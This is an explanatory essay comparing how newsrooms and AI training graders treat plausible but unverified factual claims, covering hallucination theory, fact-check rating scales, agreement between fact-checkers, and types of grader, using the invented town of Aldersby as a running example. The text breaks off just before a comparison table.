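# Plausibility or verification: how factual claims are graded in newsrooms and in AI training

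## What separates a plausible claim from a verified one?

A factual claim is a single statement that is either true or false. It is plausible if a reader or grader who does not check it is likely to believe it. It is verified if somebody has compared it with evidence that supports it, using a procedure that others could repeat. People easily mistake one property for the other. Both matter in the training of large language models, which are computer programs that write text. Companies improve these models largely by scoring their answers, many of which contain factual claims, and whoever does the scoring has to decide whether each claim deserves credit. Newspaper editors make a similar decision before they print.

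Suppose the corn exchange in Aldersby, an invented town, burned down in 1871. Asked for the date, a language model writes, "The Corn Exchange in Aldersby burned down on 9 March 1871." The sentence sounds right because Victorian market towns had corn exchanges, large old buildings caught fire, and 9 March is an ordinary day. The exact date makes it more convincing, since people seldom give the day of a fire unless they have looked it up. But the sentence would sound just as plausible with 10 March or 22 October.

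### Truth and support

Whether the sentence is true is one matter, and whether the writer had adequate evidence for it is another. That gives four cases.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| True | The fire was on 9 March, and the writer took the date from the next day's local paper. | The fire was on 9 March, and the writer guessed. |
| False | The fire was on 8 March. The paper misprinted the date and the writer copied it. | The fire was in October, and the writer guessed. |

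A reader who does not check cannot tell these four cases apart, because the sentence on the page is identical in each. By judging plausibility, they can still reject a claim that conflicts with what they already know, such as a fire on 31 February, but they cannot detect a false claim that fits what they know.

Checking determines which column of the table a claim belongs in, but it doesn't directly determine the row, because a verified claim can still be false if the newspaper it was checked against contains a misprint. A second person can find the wrong digit by comparing the same newspaper with the fire brigade's log, whereas a guess has no source to recheck.

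NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, defines confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", which excludes lucky guesses that are true but unsupported. For judging graders, a more useful definition is a specific claim stated as fact without knowledge or evidence behind it, whether or not it happens to be true, because a grader that rewards lucky guesses rewards guessing. Many papers count only the false cases, which they call "hallucination", so their figures somewhat understate confabulation in this broader sense. The gap is tiny for a question such as what day of the year a fire happened, where a blind guess is right once in 365 times, but for a yes-or-no question it is half of all guesses.

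### How developers make a language model, and where graders come in

Developers start building a language model with a very large collection of text and a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. For any stretch of text, the program assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability, and it repeats this across the whole collection. Developers call this stage pretraining, and nobody grades anything for truth during it. They call the result a base model. It writes by drawing a next token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

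A base model can respond oddly to a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then rambled about the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, completed the prompt in two tidy sentences.

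Those later stages are called post-training. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers. Next, the model writes several answers to the same question, people rank or compare them, and the developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, and the reward as at best a proxy for the real objective.

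A grader is any person, model or program whose score developers use to train or rank an AI model. Graders include the people who compare answers and the reward model that stands in for them. Developers also use LLM judges, language models prompted to score another model's answer, often against a written set of criteria called a rubric. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this kind of feedback as scalable but liable to inherit the judge's biases. The judge's score can serve directly as the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training three small models this way on about 117,000 user instructions. Graders also score finished models in the benchmark tests that help companies choose what to release.

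A program can check some answers, for example by comparing a sum with the right total or running a piece of code. The Aldersby date is harder to check. A rater without the local newspaper is in the same position as the reader who does not check, and a reward model trained on such raters' choices is in no better position.

### Why predicting the next word yields plausible errors

The problem starts in pretraining, though, before graders are involved. The training text contains so many dates that a base model can learn to put a day and a month after "burned down on". But the model can't work out the date of the Aldersby fire from other text. If the training text never mentions that date, the model will get the form of the sentence right and the date wrong, and an unwary reader will accept the error.

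Released models also make this type of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The underlying property is calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Pretraining pushes a model towards something similar, because a model that systematically assigned too much probability to its likelier statements could lower its training error by scaling those probabilities down, and the training procedure finds easy improvements like that. A well-calibrated model with no information about the fire beyond the year should spread its probability evenly over 365 days. A forecaster could honestly report a one in 365 chance for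 each day, but a text generator picks one day and states it in the same flat tone as a date that appears in its training text a thousand times.

### The error rate and the true-or-false test

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turned this intuition into a theorem in their *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It needed a proof because a model can avoid errors entirely, either by answering "I don't know" to everything or by perfectly copying an error-free source.

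Their device is a test with only two answers, valid or invalid. Half of its items are true statements from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked evenly from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sit this test. If it gives a statement more probability than a certain threshold, namely one divided by the number of plausible falsehoods, the statement counts as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid". The theorem ties the model's performance on the test to its performance as a writer:

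error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives the statements above the threshold and their probability in the real text.

In the Aldersby fire example, there are 364 wrong days, so the threshold is 1/364. The uninformed model gives every day a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, and so marks every day invalid. This is correct for the false items but wrong for the true ones, which make up half the test, so the misclassification rate is one half. Twice that is 1. The bound then subtracts 1/364, the ratio of valid dates to wrong ones, and nothing for δ, since no date lies above the threshold. The model must therefore be wrong at least 99.7% of the time when it names a day. Its actual error rate, 364 out of 365, is also 99.7%.

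The general proof is similar. A falsehood above the threshold is at least twice as probable in the model's output as in the test, which explains the factor of two. Below the threshold, a calibrated model must assign about as much total probability as the real text does. Too few true statements fall there to account for that probability, so most of it goes to false ones. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said roughly that if you cannot distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate.

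A second theorem concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. The error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data, which one could in principle count. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to err on at least 20% of birthday facts. The errors need not fall on the once-seen birthdays, which the model may well have memorised. The once-seen facts matter because they help estimate how many facts the model has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Somebody who draws a thousand facts from a huge pile and finds 200 that turned up only once should expect about one in five of the next draws to be new.

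The 20% figure leaves out three terms that the full bound subtracts: a small one for the number of possible answers (about half a percentage point for birthdays), the miscalibration δ, and a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow. The sampling term is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and about 1.5 with a hundred million. Country capitals appear so often in the training text that the once-seen share is close to zero. The bound therefore sets no meaningful minimum error rate for them, and models do rarely get them wrong.

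It is also only a lower bound. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, so by this reasoning models should rarely invent references, yet they have been notorious for doing so. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### What the result assumes

The proofs assume that the training text has no errors. Real text has many, which should only make the problem worse. The proofs also allow the text to include admissions of ignorance, so adding more of them would not invalidate the result.

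The once-seen bound also requires that the facts be arbitrary. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) contrast the publication date of *The Shining*, which no rule could have predicted, with the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754, which anyone who understands decimals can confirm without having seen it before. Many claims fall between the two. If an old letter mentioned that the Aldersby exchange was still standing at Christmas and gone by Easter, a model could guess the date of the fire with much better odds than one in 365. Uzunoglu and colleagues extend the theory to unseen statements that are more likely than chance to be true, and find that true discoveries and errors come in proportion to each other. If such statements have an even chance of being true, a model can expect one error for every discovery. A better-informed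 guess about the fire is right more often, but the model still lacks adequate support for stating an exact date.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which these results build on, has a subtler limitation. Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that a "fact" in its framework is whatever the source of the training text contains. If the source includes the Aldersby paper's misprint, the misprint counts as a fact. The mathematics therefore covers agreement with a body of text, but not whether that text is accurate.

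Calibration is the assumption that matters most for what follows, and Miao and Kearns (2025) tested it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They first trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned small language models on synthetic biographies and deliberately made them less calibrated by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. In one model this cut hallucination by roughly 40%, with the share of once-seen facts unchanged. In two others, from the GPT-2 family, the reduction was only 8–10%, and it appeared only when the repetition came early. These are toy settings, but the results support the idea that there is a trade-off between reducing errors and staying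 calibrated.

### Why the bound does not hold after later training

A model can therefore give up calibration during post-training and so avoid the bound. Kalai and colleagues gave a trivial counterexample in their 2025 preprint: a question-and-answer database with a calculator that answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Vempala sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the hallucination rate to zero. Claims that hallucination is mathematically inevitable for all language models therefore overstate what these theorems prove.

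Calibration deteriorates after pretraining. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. When base models answered directly and 70% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this match between agreement and accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that across six pairs of models before and after instruction tuning, accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, while calibration error rose by 13.1%.

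That is less encouraging than it may sound, because a model can be miscalibrated in more than one way. It could stop naming dates it has no evidence for, but it could also answer 9 March every time with complete confidence, which is no more accurate than picking a day at random. Das and Srivastava prove a general version of this within the older framework: a model that puts any probability on unseen arbitrary statements will almost certainly produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated and whether it spreads its guesses widely or concentrates them. They leave open the remedy of feedback, in which someone evaluates the model's statements and the results are used to train it further.

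In post-training the feedback comes from the grader, so what the grader can see matters a great deal. Scoring rules can reward abstention (declining to answer), and a newsroom can ask where a date came from before printing it. A grader that does neither and sees only the sentence has no reason to score it differently if the date is 9 March or 22 October.

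## How do newsrooms verify a claim, and what do they say when proof is missing?

Newsrooms check their own reporters' work before publication. Some also publish fact-checks, which are articles examining a claim already made in public by somebody else, often a politician or an anonymous social media account. The research is much the same in both cases, but an editor can cut an unsupported claim from a draft, while fact-checkers are writing about a claim that is already public and need a label for it.

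### Checking before publication

Suppose a reporter hands in a draft saying that the Aldersby corn exchange burned down on 9 March 1871. The editor asks how the reporter knows. If the reporter cites the next day's local paper, the editor can look at the page. If the reporter replies that everybody in Aldersby says so, the editor may ask for a second, independent source. The fire brigade's log would be independent of the newspaper, but a 1950s guidebook that copied its date from the paper would not, because it would repeat any misprint.

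Some magazines also employ checkers, who take no part in writing the articles. A checker marks every factual statement, including routine ones such as job titles and distances, and traces each to a document, a recording or a person who would know. This takes far longer than asking the reporter a few pointed questions, so daily papers and news agencies tend to leave most of the checking to the reporter and the editor.

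When a newsroom can't find a source for a claim, it can cut the sentence or weaken it to what the evidence supports, for example by replacing an exact date with "in the spring of 1871". It can also attribute the claim, as in "The fire broke out on 9 March, according to the vicar." This changes what is being claimed, because the new sentence is true if the vicar said it, even if the vicar is wrong. A hurried reader may well miss the difference.

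Readers see almost none of this work, and nobody outside the newsroom can count the sentences an editor cut. Fact-checks are easier to study because the checkers publish their evidence with their verdict. The editor of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, told the American Press Institute that the reporting is much like work on a traditional news story, with documents to review and experts to interview, except that the finished article takes the reader through the evidence in detail.

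### The steps of a published fact-check

PolitiFact has been rating claims in American politics since 2007. Its founding editor, Adair, set out the procedure in *Principles of PolitiFact* (2013), which the site used to republish a couple of times a year. The site has since rewritten its methodology. In *PolitiFact's fact-checking methodology*, Holan credits much of the newer version to the code of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which accredits fact-checking organisations around the world. Independent assessors judge each applicant against 31 criteria, listed in the IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*.

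Fact-checkers begin by choosing a claim. PolitiFact's staff ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, whether it may mislead, whether it matters, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. The first question rules out opinions. Check Your Fact, another American site, is stricter. According to its *Our Methodology*, editors approve a pitch only if the checker can clearly establish or rebut the claim. Rules like these exclude many of the hardest cases, because a claim with no evidence either way may never get a rating. As a result, a site's archive probably makes public claims look easier to settle than they are.

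The checker then asks the speaker for evidence. *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking* (Holan, 2022) recommends this as the first research step, and Snopes, an older site that specialises in internet rumours, generally starts the same way, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Holan's reason is that people seldom invent a claim from nothing, so whatever they relied on is a good place to start. The IFCN asks its members to contact the speaker where they can. It lets them check the original claim even if the speaker doesn't reply or answers with new caveats.

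The checker then looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. Holan lists earlier fact-checks, repeated searches in different words, specialist databases, experts and books. Checkers use earlier fact-checks to find sources, which they must then confirm independently. They ask experts questions such as "Is there anyone whose opinion you respect that might disagree with you?" The IFCN's code calls for the best available primary source, meaning the original record rather than a later account of it, and for more than one named source on each key element of a claim, unless only one relevant source exists. The article must set out both the evidence that appears to support the claim and the evidence against it.

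The IFCN wants fact-checkers to describe their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work, except where naming a source would put that person in danger. PolitiFact publishes a list of sources with every rating and relies on on-the-record interviews; Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checkers* reports that PolitiFact prohibits off-the-record sources altogether. An ordinary news story can rest on an official whose name only the reporter and the editor know, and the reader has to trust them. Readers need less trust for a fact-check done to these standards, because they can open the same documents.

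A PolitiFact writer finishes the article with a recommended rating, and a panel of at least three editors reviews it and decides. At the AJC, the Atlanta newspaper that ran PolitiFact's Georgia edition, the editors debated the recommendation and decided by majority vote. If PolitiFact later discovers an error, it adds a labelled note to the article. If the error is serious enough to put the rating in doubt, the panel meets again, and PolitiFact puts any new ruling at the top of the article with an explanation.

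This work is slow, and the AJC told its readers that researching a single claim could take hours, a few days or longer. Fact-checkers have also been scrambling for funds since Meta, the owner of Facebook, ended its American fact-checking programme in early 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026). Most projects have carried on, though the lab counted about 4% fewer than in the previous June.

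### Ratings and the burden of proof

PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale called the Truth-O-Meter. The definitions below follow the 2013 text, and the site's running list, *Latest Fact-checks*, still used the same six ratings in 2026.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| Mostly True | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
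| Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous |

All six ratings describe how accurate a claim is, with some allowance for missing context, but not how well anyone has supported it. The scale therefore has no obvious place for a claim when nobody can tell whether it is true or false.

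When a claim lacks proof, PolitiFact's writers try to verify it themselves, but, in Adair's words, "the burden of proof is on the person making the statement". This rule determines who loses when there isn't enough evidence. A checker who rules against a speaker for lack of evidence hasn't found that the claim is false, just as a court that acquits for lack of evidence hasn't found that the defendant is innocent.

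There are good reasons for the rule. Speakers presumably had some reason for what they said, and they can produce it far more easily than a stranger can reconstruct it. Without the rule, a politician could assert anything uncheckable and leave journalists to disprove it. But the word "False" seems questionable, because many readers will take it to mean that the opposite is true. That does little harm when the claim is a blind guess at the date of the Aldersby fire, which is almost certainly wrong anyway. But if the claim is that the mayor watched the fire, and there is no evidence either way, the label will be wrong about half the time.

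Snopes rates many claims on a five-step scale from True to False, with extra ratings for things like satire and miscaptioned photographs. Its *Fact Check Ratings* explains that a one-word choice between true and false can itself mislead. Snopes uses a separate label, *Unproven*, when its checkers have examined the available evidence and found it "inconclusive or self-contradictory". Claims with this label include the story that 200 Nebraska farmers kept silent at an auction so that a man could buy back his farm, and the saying, credited to the anthropologist Margaret Mead, that the first sign of civilisation is a healed femur.

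Voice of San Diego, a local news site in California, added its own label, "Unfounded", which its *Fact Check* gives a claim if "There is insufficient evidence to back up this statement." The other ratings are True, Mostly True, A Stretch (some truth, but without context that could significantly alter the impression), Misleading (an element of truth, badly distorted), False, and Huckster Propaganda (a false claim whose author could reasonably be expected to know better). "Unfounded" differs slightly from "Unproven" because a checker who uses it also criticizes the speaker, rather than only reporting where the search for evidence ended. Voice of San Diego introduced the rating as a way to call out people whose statements evidence can neither confirm nor disprove.

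The same announcement raised the question of what should happen if evidence turns up later. Under PolitiFact's rules, a ruling depends on the information available when the speaker made the statement. That seems right for "Unfounded" too. If a diary found next year shows that the mayor was at the fire, the claim was true, but the person who made it without evidence was still guessing. A "False" rating is harder to defend, because a reader who knows about the diary will think the checker got it wrong.

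Some newsrooms combine "false" and "unsupported" in a single verdict. In his 2026 State of the Union address, President Trump said he had secured commitments for more than $18 trillion of new investment. CBS News' *Fact checking Trump's 2026 State of the Union address* (2026) found no evidence of commitments close to that scale and labelled the claim "False/not supported". Readers have to go to the details to learn which of the two applies. People who write labels for an AI grader also have to choose between one category and two.

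### A rumour with an unnamed source

In early April 2021 the rapper DMX was on life support in a New York hospital after a heart attack. On 8 April a gossip site, MTO News, quoted an unnamed family member saying DMX had recently received a Covid-19 vaccine so that he could travel and perform. DMX died the next day, aged 50. Posts carrying the headline "DMX Received Covid Vaccine Days Before Heart Attack" drew tens of thousands of interactions on Facebook and Instagram.

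The claim was plausible. Snopes pointed out that New York had opened vaccination to people aged 50 and over on 22 March, about a week and a half before DMX's heart attack. Many New Yorkers his age must have had a first dose in that time.

PolitiFact checked the claim in McCarthy's *Fact-checking unproven claims that rapper DMX suffered heart attack* (2021), which lists sixteen sources. McCarthy asked MTO News, where the headline originated, and DMX's manager for comment, but neither replied. The family and the hospital did not mention a vaccine in their statements. McCarthy also consulted a vaccine specialist, looked into MTO News's record of unsubstantiated stories, and cited a review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC had received 2,794 reports of deaths among people vaccinated in a campaign of more than 167 million doses, and had found no evidence that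 vaccination contributed to them.

Much of this evidence concerns whether a vaccine killed DMX. The posts insinuated that, but the claim PolitiFact rated was only that he had received a vaccine days before his heart attack. McCarthy wrote that PolitiFact could not verify whether he had. On 12 April PolitiFact ruled, "Because this claim lacks supporting evidence, we rate it False." Three days later McCarthy added a statement from DMX's lawyer, Murray Richman, that neither Covid nor a vaccine had caused the death, and the rating stayed the same.

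Other checkers handled the missing proof differently. Snopes had published on 9 April, saying that the rumour rested on one anonymous source and that DMX could still have had a vaccine at some point. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of several sites' verdicts, lists the Snopes rating as Unproven. In Britain, Full Fact gave its verdict in *No evidence rapper DMX had Covid-19 vaccine before his death* as a sentence instead of a rating. It said there was no evidence that he had been vaccinated just before the heart attack, and none that Covid vaccines cause heart attacks. But for Facebook's fact-checking scheme, in which it took part, Full Fact rated the claim false "because there is no evidence".

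Full Fact cited one piece of evidence about the vaccination itself, a *USA Today* report in which Richman said DMX had not had a vaccine in the week before the heart attack and that he wasn't sure about any earlier date. A named lawyer is a better source than an anonymous relative in a gossip story, so by then there seemed to be some evidence against the claim. PolitiFact, however, based its ruling on the burden of proof, not on Richman's statement. Anyone who read only the word "False" would have thought somebody had established that DMX was unvaccinated.

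### How far checkers agree

If verification is a repeatable procedure, two fact-checkers who examine the same claim should usually reach the same verdict. Studies testing this have produced headlines ranging from "fact-checkers can't agree" to near-perfect consensus, mostly because the researchers counted in different ways.

Chloe Lim, a political scientist then at Stanford, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and reached a sceptical result. The *Post* gives true statements a Geppetto Checkmark and others one to four Pinocchios, from one for shading the facts to four for what it calls whoppers. Lim converted both scales to five steps. The final paper, *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018), found that only about one statement in ten had a verdict from both organisations. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often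 in the range of "Half True" and "Mostly False". Lim suggests that politicians sometimes word their claims ambiguously on purpose.

Lim's measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people choosing labels at random will sometimes match:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. According to the abstract of Lim's 2017 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), the fact-checkers' kappa was 0.52, much lower than social scientists accept when they code data. For the published version, Arnold (2024), in *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective*, a column hostile to fact-checkers, gives 49 matching ratings out of 77 and a kappa of 0.47. Those figures imply that the checkers would have agreed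 on about 31% of the claims by chance. They agreed on 64%, a little under half of the way from 31% to 100%.

The checkers objected to a different figure in Lim's draft, which said that 14 of 70 statements received "two completely opposite ratings". News sites repeated the figure, but Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that runs the IFCN, replied that the correct number was zero. On Lim's own five-step scales, no claim received a 1 from one organisation and a 4 or 5 from the other. The opposites appeared only after Lim split each scale in two, counting Half True and Two Pinocchios as accurate. Four claims then counted as contradictions because PolitiFact rated them Mostly False and the *Post* gave them Two Pinocchios, although those ratings are next to each other. Three more counted because PolitiFact rated them Half True and the *Post* gave them Three Pinocchios.

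Glenn Kessler, who ran the *Post*'s Fact Checker, told Poynter that the line between Two Pinocchios and Three is fuzzy. Holan, speaking for PolitiFact, thought the matching was too rigid, since Two Pinocchios might correspond to Half True or Mostly False. Both said the rating only summarizes the article beneath it. Poynter is hardly neutral here, and its author disclosed having run a fact-checking site that used ratings, but the arithmetic is sound and refutes the claim of "opposites". The middle of the scale is still a problem. If the people who award the ratings can't say which step on one scale matches which on the other, a reader can't learn much from the difference between Half True and Mostly False. Poynter also mentions that Michelle Amazeen's earlier research on television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns found much more consistency, but that research treated every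 degree of inaccuracy as the same.

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the same two organisations on Donald Trump's first-term statements. They searched the *Post*'s database for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse and found 77.4% of them, whereas Lim had found an overlap of one in ten. The *Post* had tried to record every false or misleading claim Trump made in office, and ended with more than 30,000, so its database was bound to include most of what PolitiFact picked.

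PolitiFact's and the *Post*'s ratings of how false claims were had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. Agreement was nearly perfect on claims PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire and fell steadily towards the middle of its scale. The number of Pinocchios the *Post* gave to Half True claims seemed random. For example, the *Post* gave Four Pinocchios to Trump's statement "I've won awards on environmental protection". PolitiFact rated it Half True because Trump had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State after a plan for a golf course there failed.

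Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a statement is true or false. Their main comparison could hardly have found disagreement, because the database they used held only statements with two or more Pinocchios, so any claim they found in it had already failed at both organisations. Their smaller tests provide better evidence. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, one appeared in the *Post*'s list of falsehoods, though the search covered only verbatim matches. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact ratings, Snopes had checked 8 of the claims and another site, FactCheck.org, had checked 21, with no disagreement over truth or falsehood. The four researchers also checked ten statements themselves without consulting published fact-checks. They all agreed on eight, and on each of the other two, one researcher thought the claim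 was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so.

The most favourable figure comes from Lee and colleagues, who collected 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between 2016 and August 2022. Software matched 749 Snopes claims to PolitiFact claims with similar wording. The two sites rated 521 of these pairs identically, or 69.6%. The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted them by why the ratings differed.

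| Why the ratings differed | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories | 98 |
| The checkers focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One checked earlier than the other (Unproven against False) | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The single contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and face deportation. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked the claim that Carson had said illegal immigrants caught voting should be stripped of citizenship, and neither disputed his wording. Snopes read "anyone" as referring to immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated it Mostly False.

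Only one of the 749 pairs was a direct contradiction, but counting only that one as a conflict means treating the other 227 differences as minor. Fifty-seven of them plainly are, because the software mistakenly paired different claims. In one such pair, Snopes confirmed that five people died in the Capitol riot, and PolitiFact rejected a claim that only one had. Leaving those pairs out raises the rate of identical ratings to 75%. The 59 differences of focus look more like real differences of judgement. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because their office budgets had gone up. Both knew that salaries hadn't changed since 2009, but they differed over how much credit to give a false claim for being close to something true.

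The paper uses the DMX rumour as its example of a difference in timing, but timing seems a weak explanation there. Although PolitiFact published three days after Snopes, both had the same anonymous quotation and the same statements from the family and the hospital, and the lawyer's comments came after both articles. PolitiFact, unlike Snopes, had no rating for unproven claims. The 69.6% agreement rate also calls for caution, because Lee and colleagues examined only the pairs that disagreed. Some of the 521 agreements may be mismatched claims too, and since most fact-checks end in False or Mostly False, two ratings of unrelated claims will often coincide. Unlike Lim's kappa, the agreement rate is not corrected for chance.

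The choice of claims also affects comparisons between fact-checkers. Lim studied statements by candidates for president and vice-president, which tend to mix fact with spin. Snopes checks rumours, and those that PolitiFact has also checked are probably more often simple fabrications. A fair comparison requires giving all the checkers the same claims.

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers each researched the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's systems had selected partly because they looked likely to mislead. All three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, and two of the three agreed on another 42%. Kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.38. On a finer scale of accuracy, the average correlation between checkers was 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.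 These figures probably understate how well checkers would agree on a single claim, such as the date of a fire, because a whole article is harder to rate when it may contain a dozen facts and a slanted headline.

Allen and colleagues also showed the headlines and opening sentences of the same articles to 1,128 ordinary Americans, who rated them without doing any research. Individual ratings of this kind are noisy, but the average rating from eight people who could see the publisher's name, with both political sides weighted equally, had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average rating. That isn't significantly lower than the correlation of 0.62 between one professional and another. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three professionals' ratings is less noisy than a single professional's. Even so, if a crowd of 26 saw one article that most of the professionals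 had called true and one that they hadn't, it would rate the first higher 86% of the time.

Plausibility can be a decent guide to truth when the people judging it know something relevant, such as which publishers invent stories or how hospitals usually behave. Averaging their judgments cancels out their separate mistakes, but it can't supply a fact that none of them has. The crowd did worse on articles the professionals disagreed about, where the equivalent figure was between 74% and 78%.

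## How do AI graders treat a plausible claim with no source?

AI graders have the same limitation as a crowd that does no research. A grader works from what its developers give it along with the answer and, if it is a language model, from what it retained in training. That is often enough to judge famous facts but not the date of a fire in Aldersby, for which the verdict depends on what else the developers supply and which verdicts they allow.

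### Four kinds of grader

The simplest kind of grader compares each answer with a reference answer that somebody wrote in advance. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, works like this. A language model reads the question, the reference and the new answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Before the Aldersby fire could go into such a test, a question writer would have to look up the date, so a person does check the fact. But the grade doesn't show whether the model had any support for its answer. If the reference gives 9 March, a model that guessed 9 March gets the same grade as one that had read the newspaper.

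References also leave things out. If the answer adds that a clerk started the fire by knocking over a lamp, SimpleQA's grader ignores the lamp as long as the date is right and nothing contradicts the reference. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and reject a claim because the reference omits it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges on finding unfaithful sentences in summaries of articles. Some had the original article, some had an acceptable reference summary, and some had neither. The judge with only the reference summary scored 0.552, slightly worse than the 0.565 of the judge with neither, and two repeat runs gave almost the same figure. It had flagged faithful sentences that the reference didn't mention. Even a judge that had the article did much worse once it also had the reference. Adding the reference removed 82% of the article's benefit to precision, which is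 the share of flagged sentences that are actually unfaithful.

A reward model gets the question and the answer, usually with no reference, and returns a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula. For two answers, A and B, the reward model produces a score each, r, and the two scores imply a probability that a rater would prefer A:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

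Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in its data more probable, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

A rater without the local newspaper might have to choose between "The exchange burned down on 9 March 1871" and "The exchange burned down in 1871, but I don't know the exact date". If the rater picks the exact date because it is more informative, training will raise the score of answers like it. The formula doesn't account for whether the rater checked. No particular score can mean "unsupported" either, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A score can only be interpreted by comparing it with another score from the same reward model.

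LLM judges are more flexible. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes them as taking a set of criteria, one or more answers and, optionally, a reference. A judge can return a score, a ranking or a label, along with an explanation and suggestions for improvement. It therefore has a category for unsupported claims only if somebody writes one into the rubric.

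Some rubrics have no category for a plausible claim with no source. In one prompt from *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), the judge compares two answers to a scientific question for relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations, and replies with "A" or "B". The judge gets the question and the two answers, but not the cited papers.

The judge in *FindLink* (2026), a test of scientific question answering, has much stricter instructions, close to an editor asking a reporter how they know something. It receives a fixed body of evidence, may not use the web or facts it remembers, and scores each answer from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. If the evidence contradicts or doesn't support a central claim, the answer normally can't score above 2. The rubric also states that "A valid identifier alone does not prove support", so a reference earns no points just for being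 real. A justified abstention can count as correct.

The last kind of grader looks for evidence itself. It splits an answer into claims, then searches for each one and labels it. SAFE, a checker that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, has the labels "supported", "not supported" and "irrelevant". It could mark the date as supported if it found a scan of the Aldersby paper from 10 March 1871, but if the only copy is in a county archive, the search will find nothing and the date will count as not supported.

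The table shows how these graders, as well as PolitiFact and Snopes, would treat the answer "The Corn Exchange in Aldersby burned down on 9 March 1871". It assumes that the model gave no source, that the two sites agreed to check the claim, and that no search found evidence for or against it.
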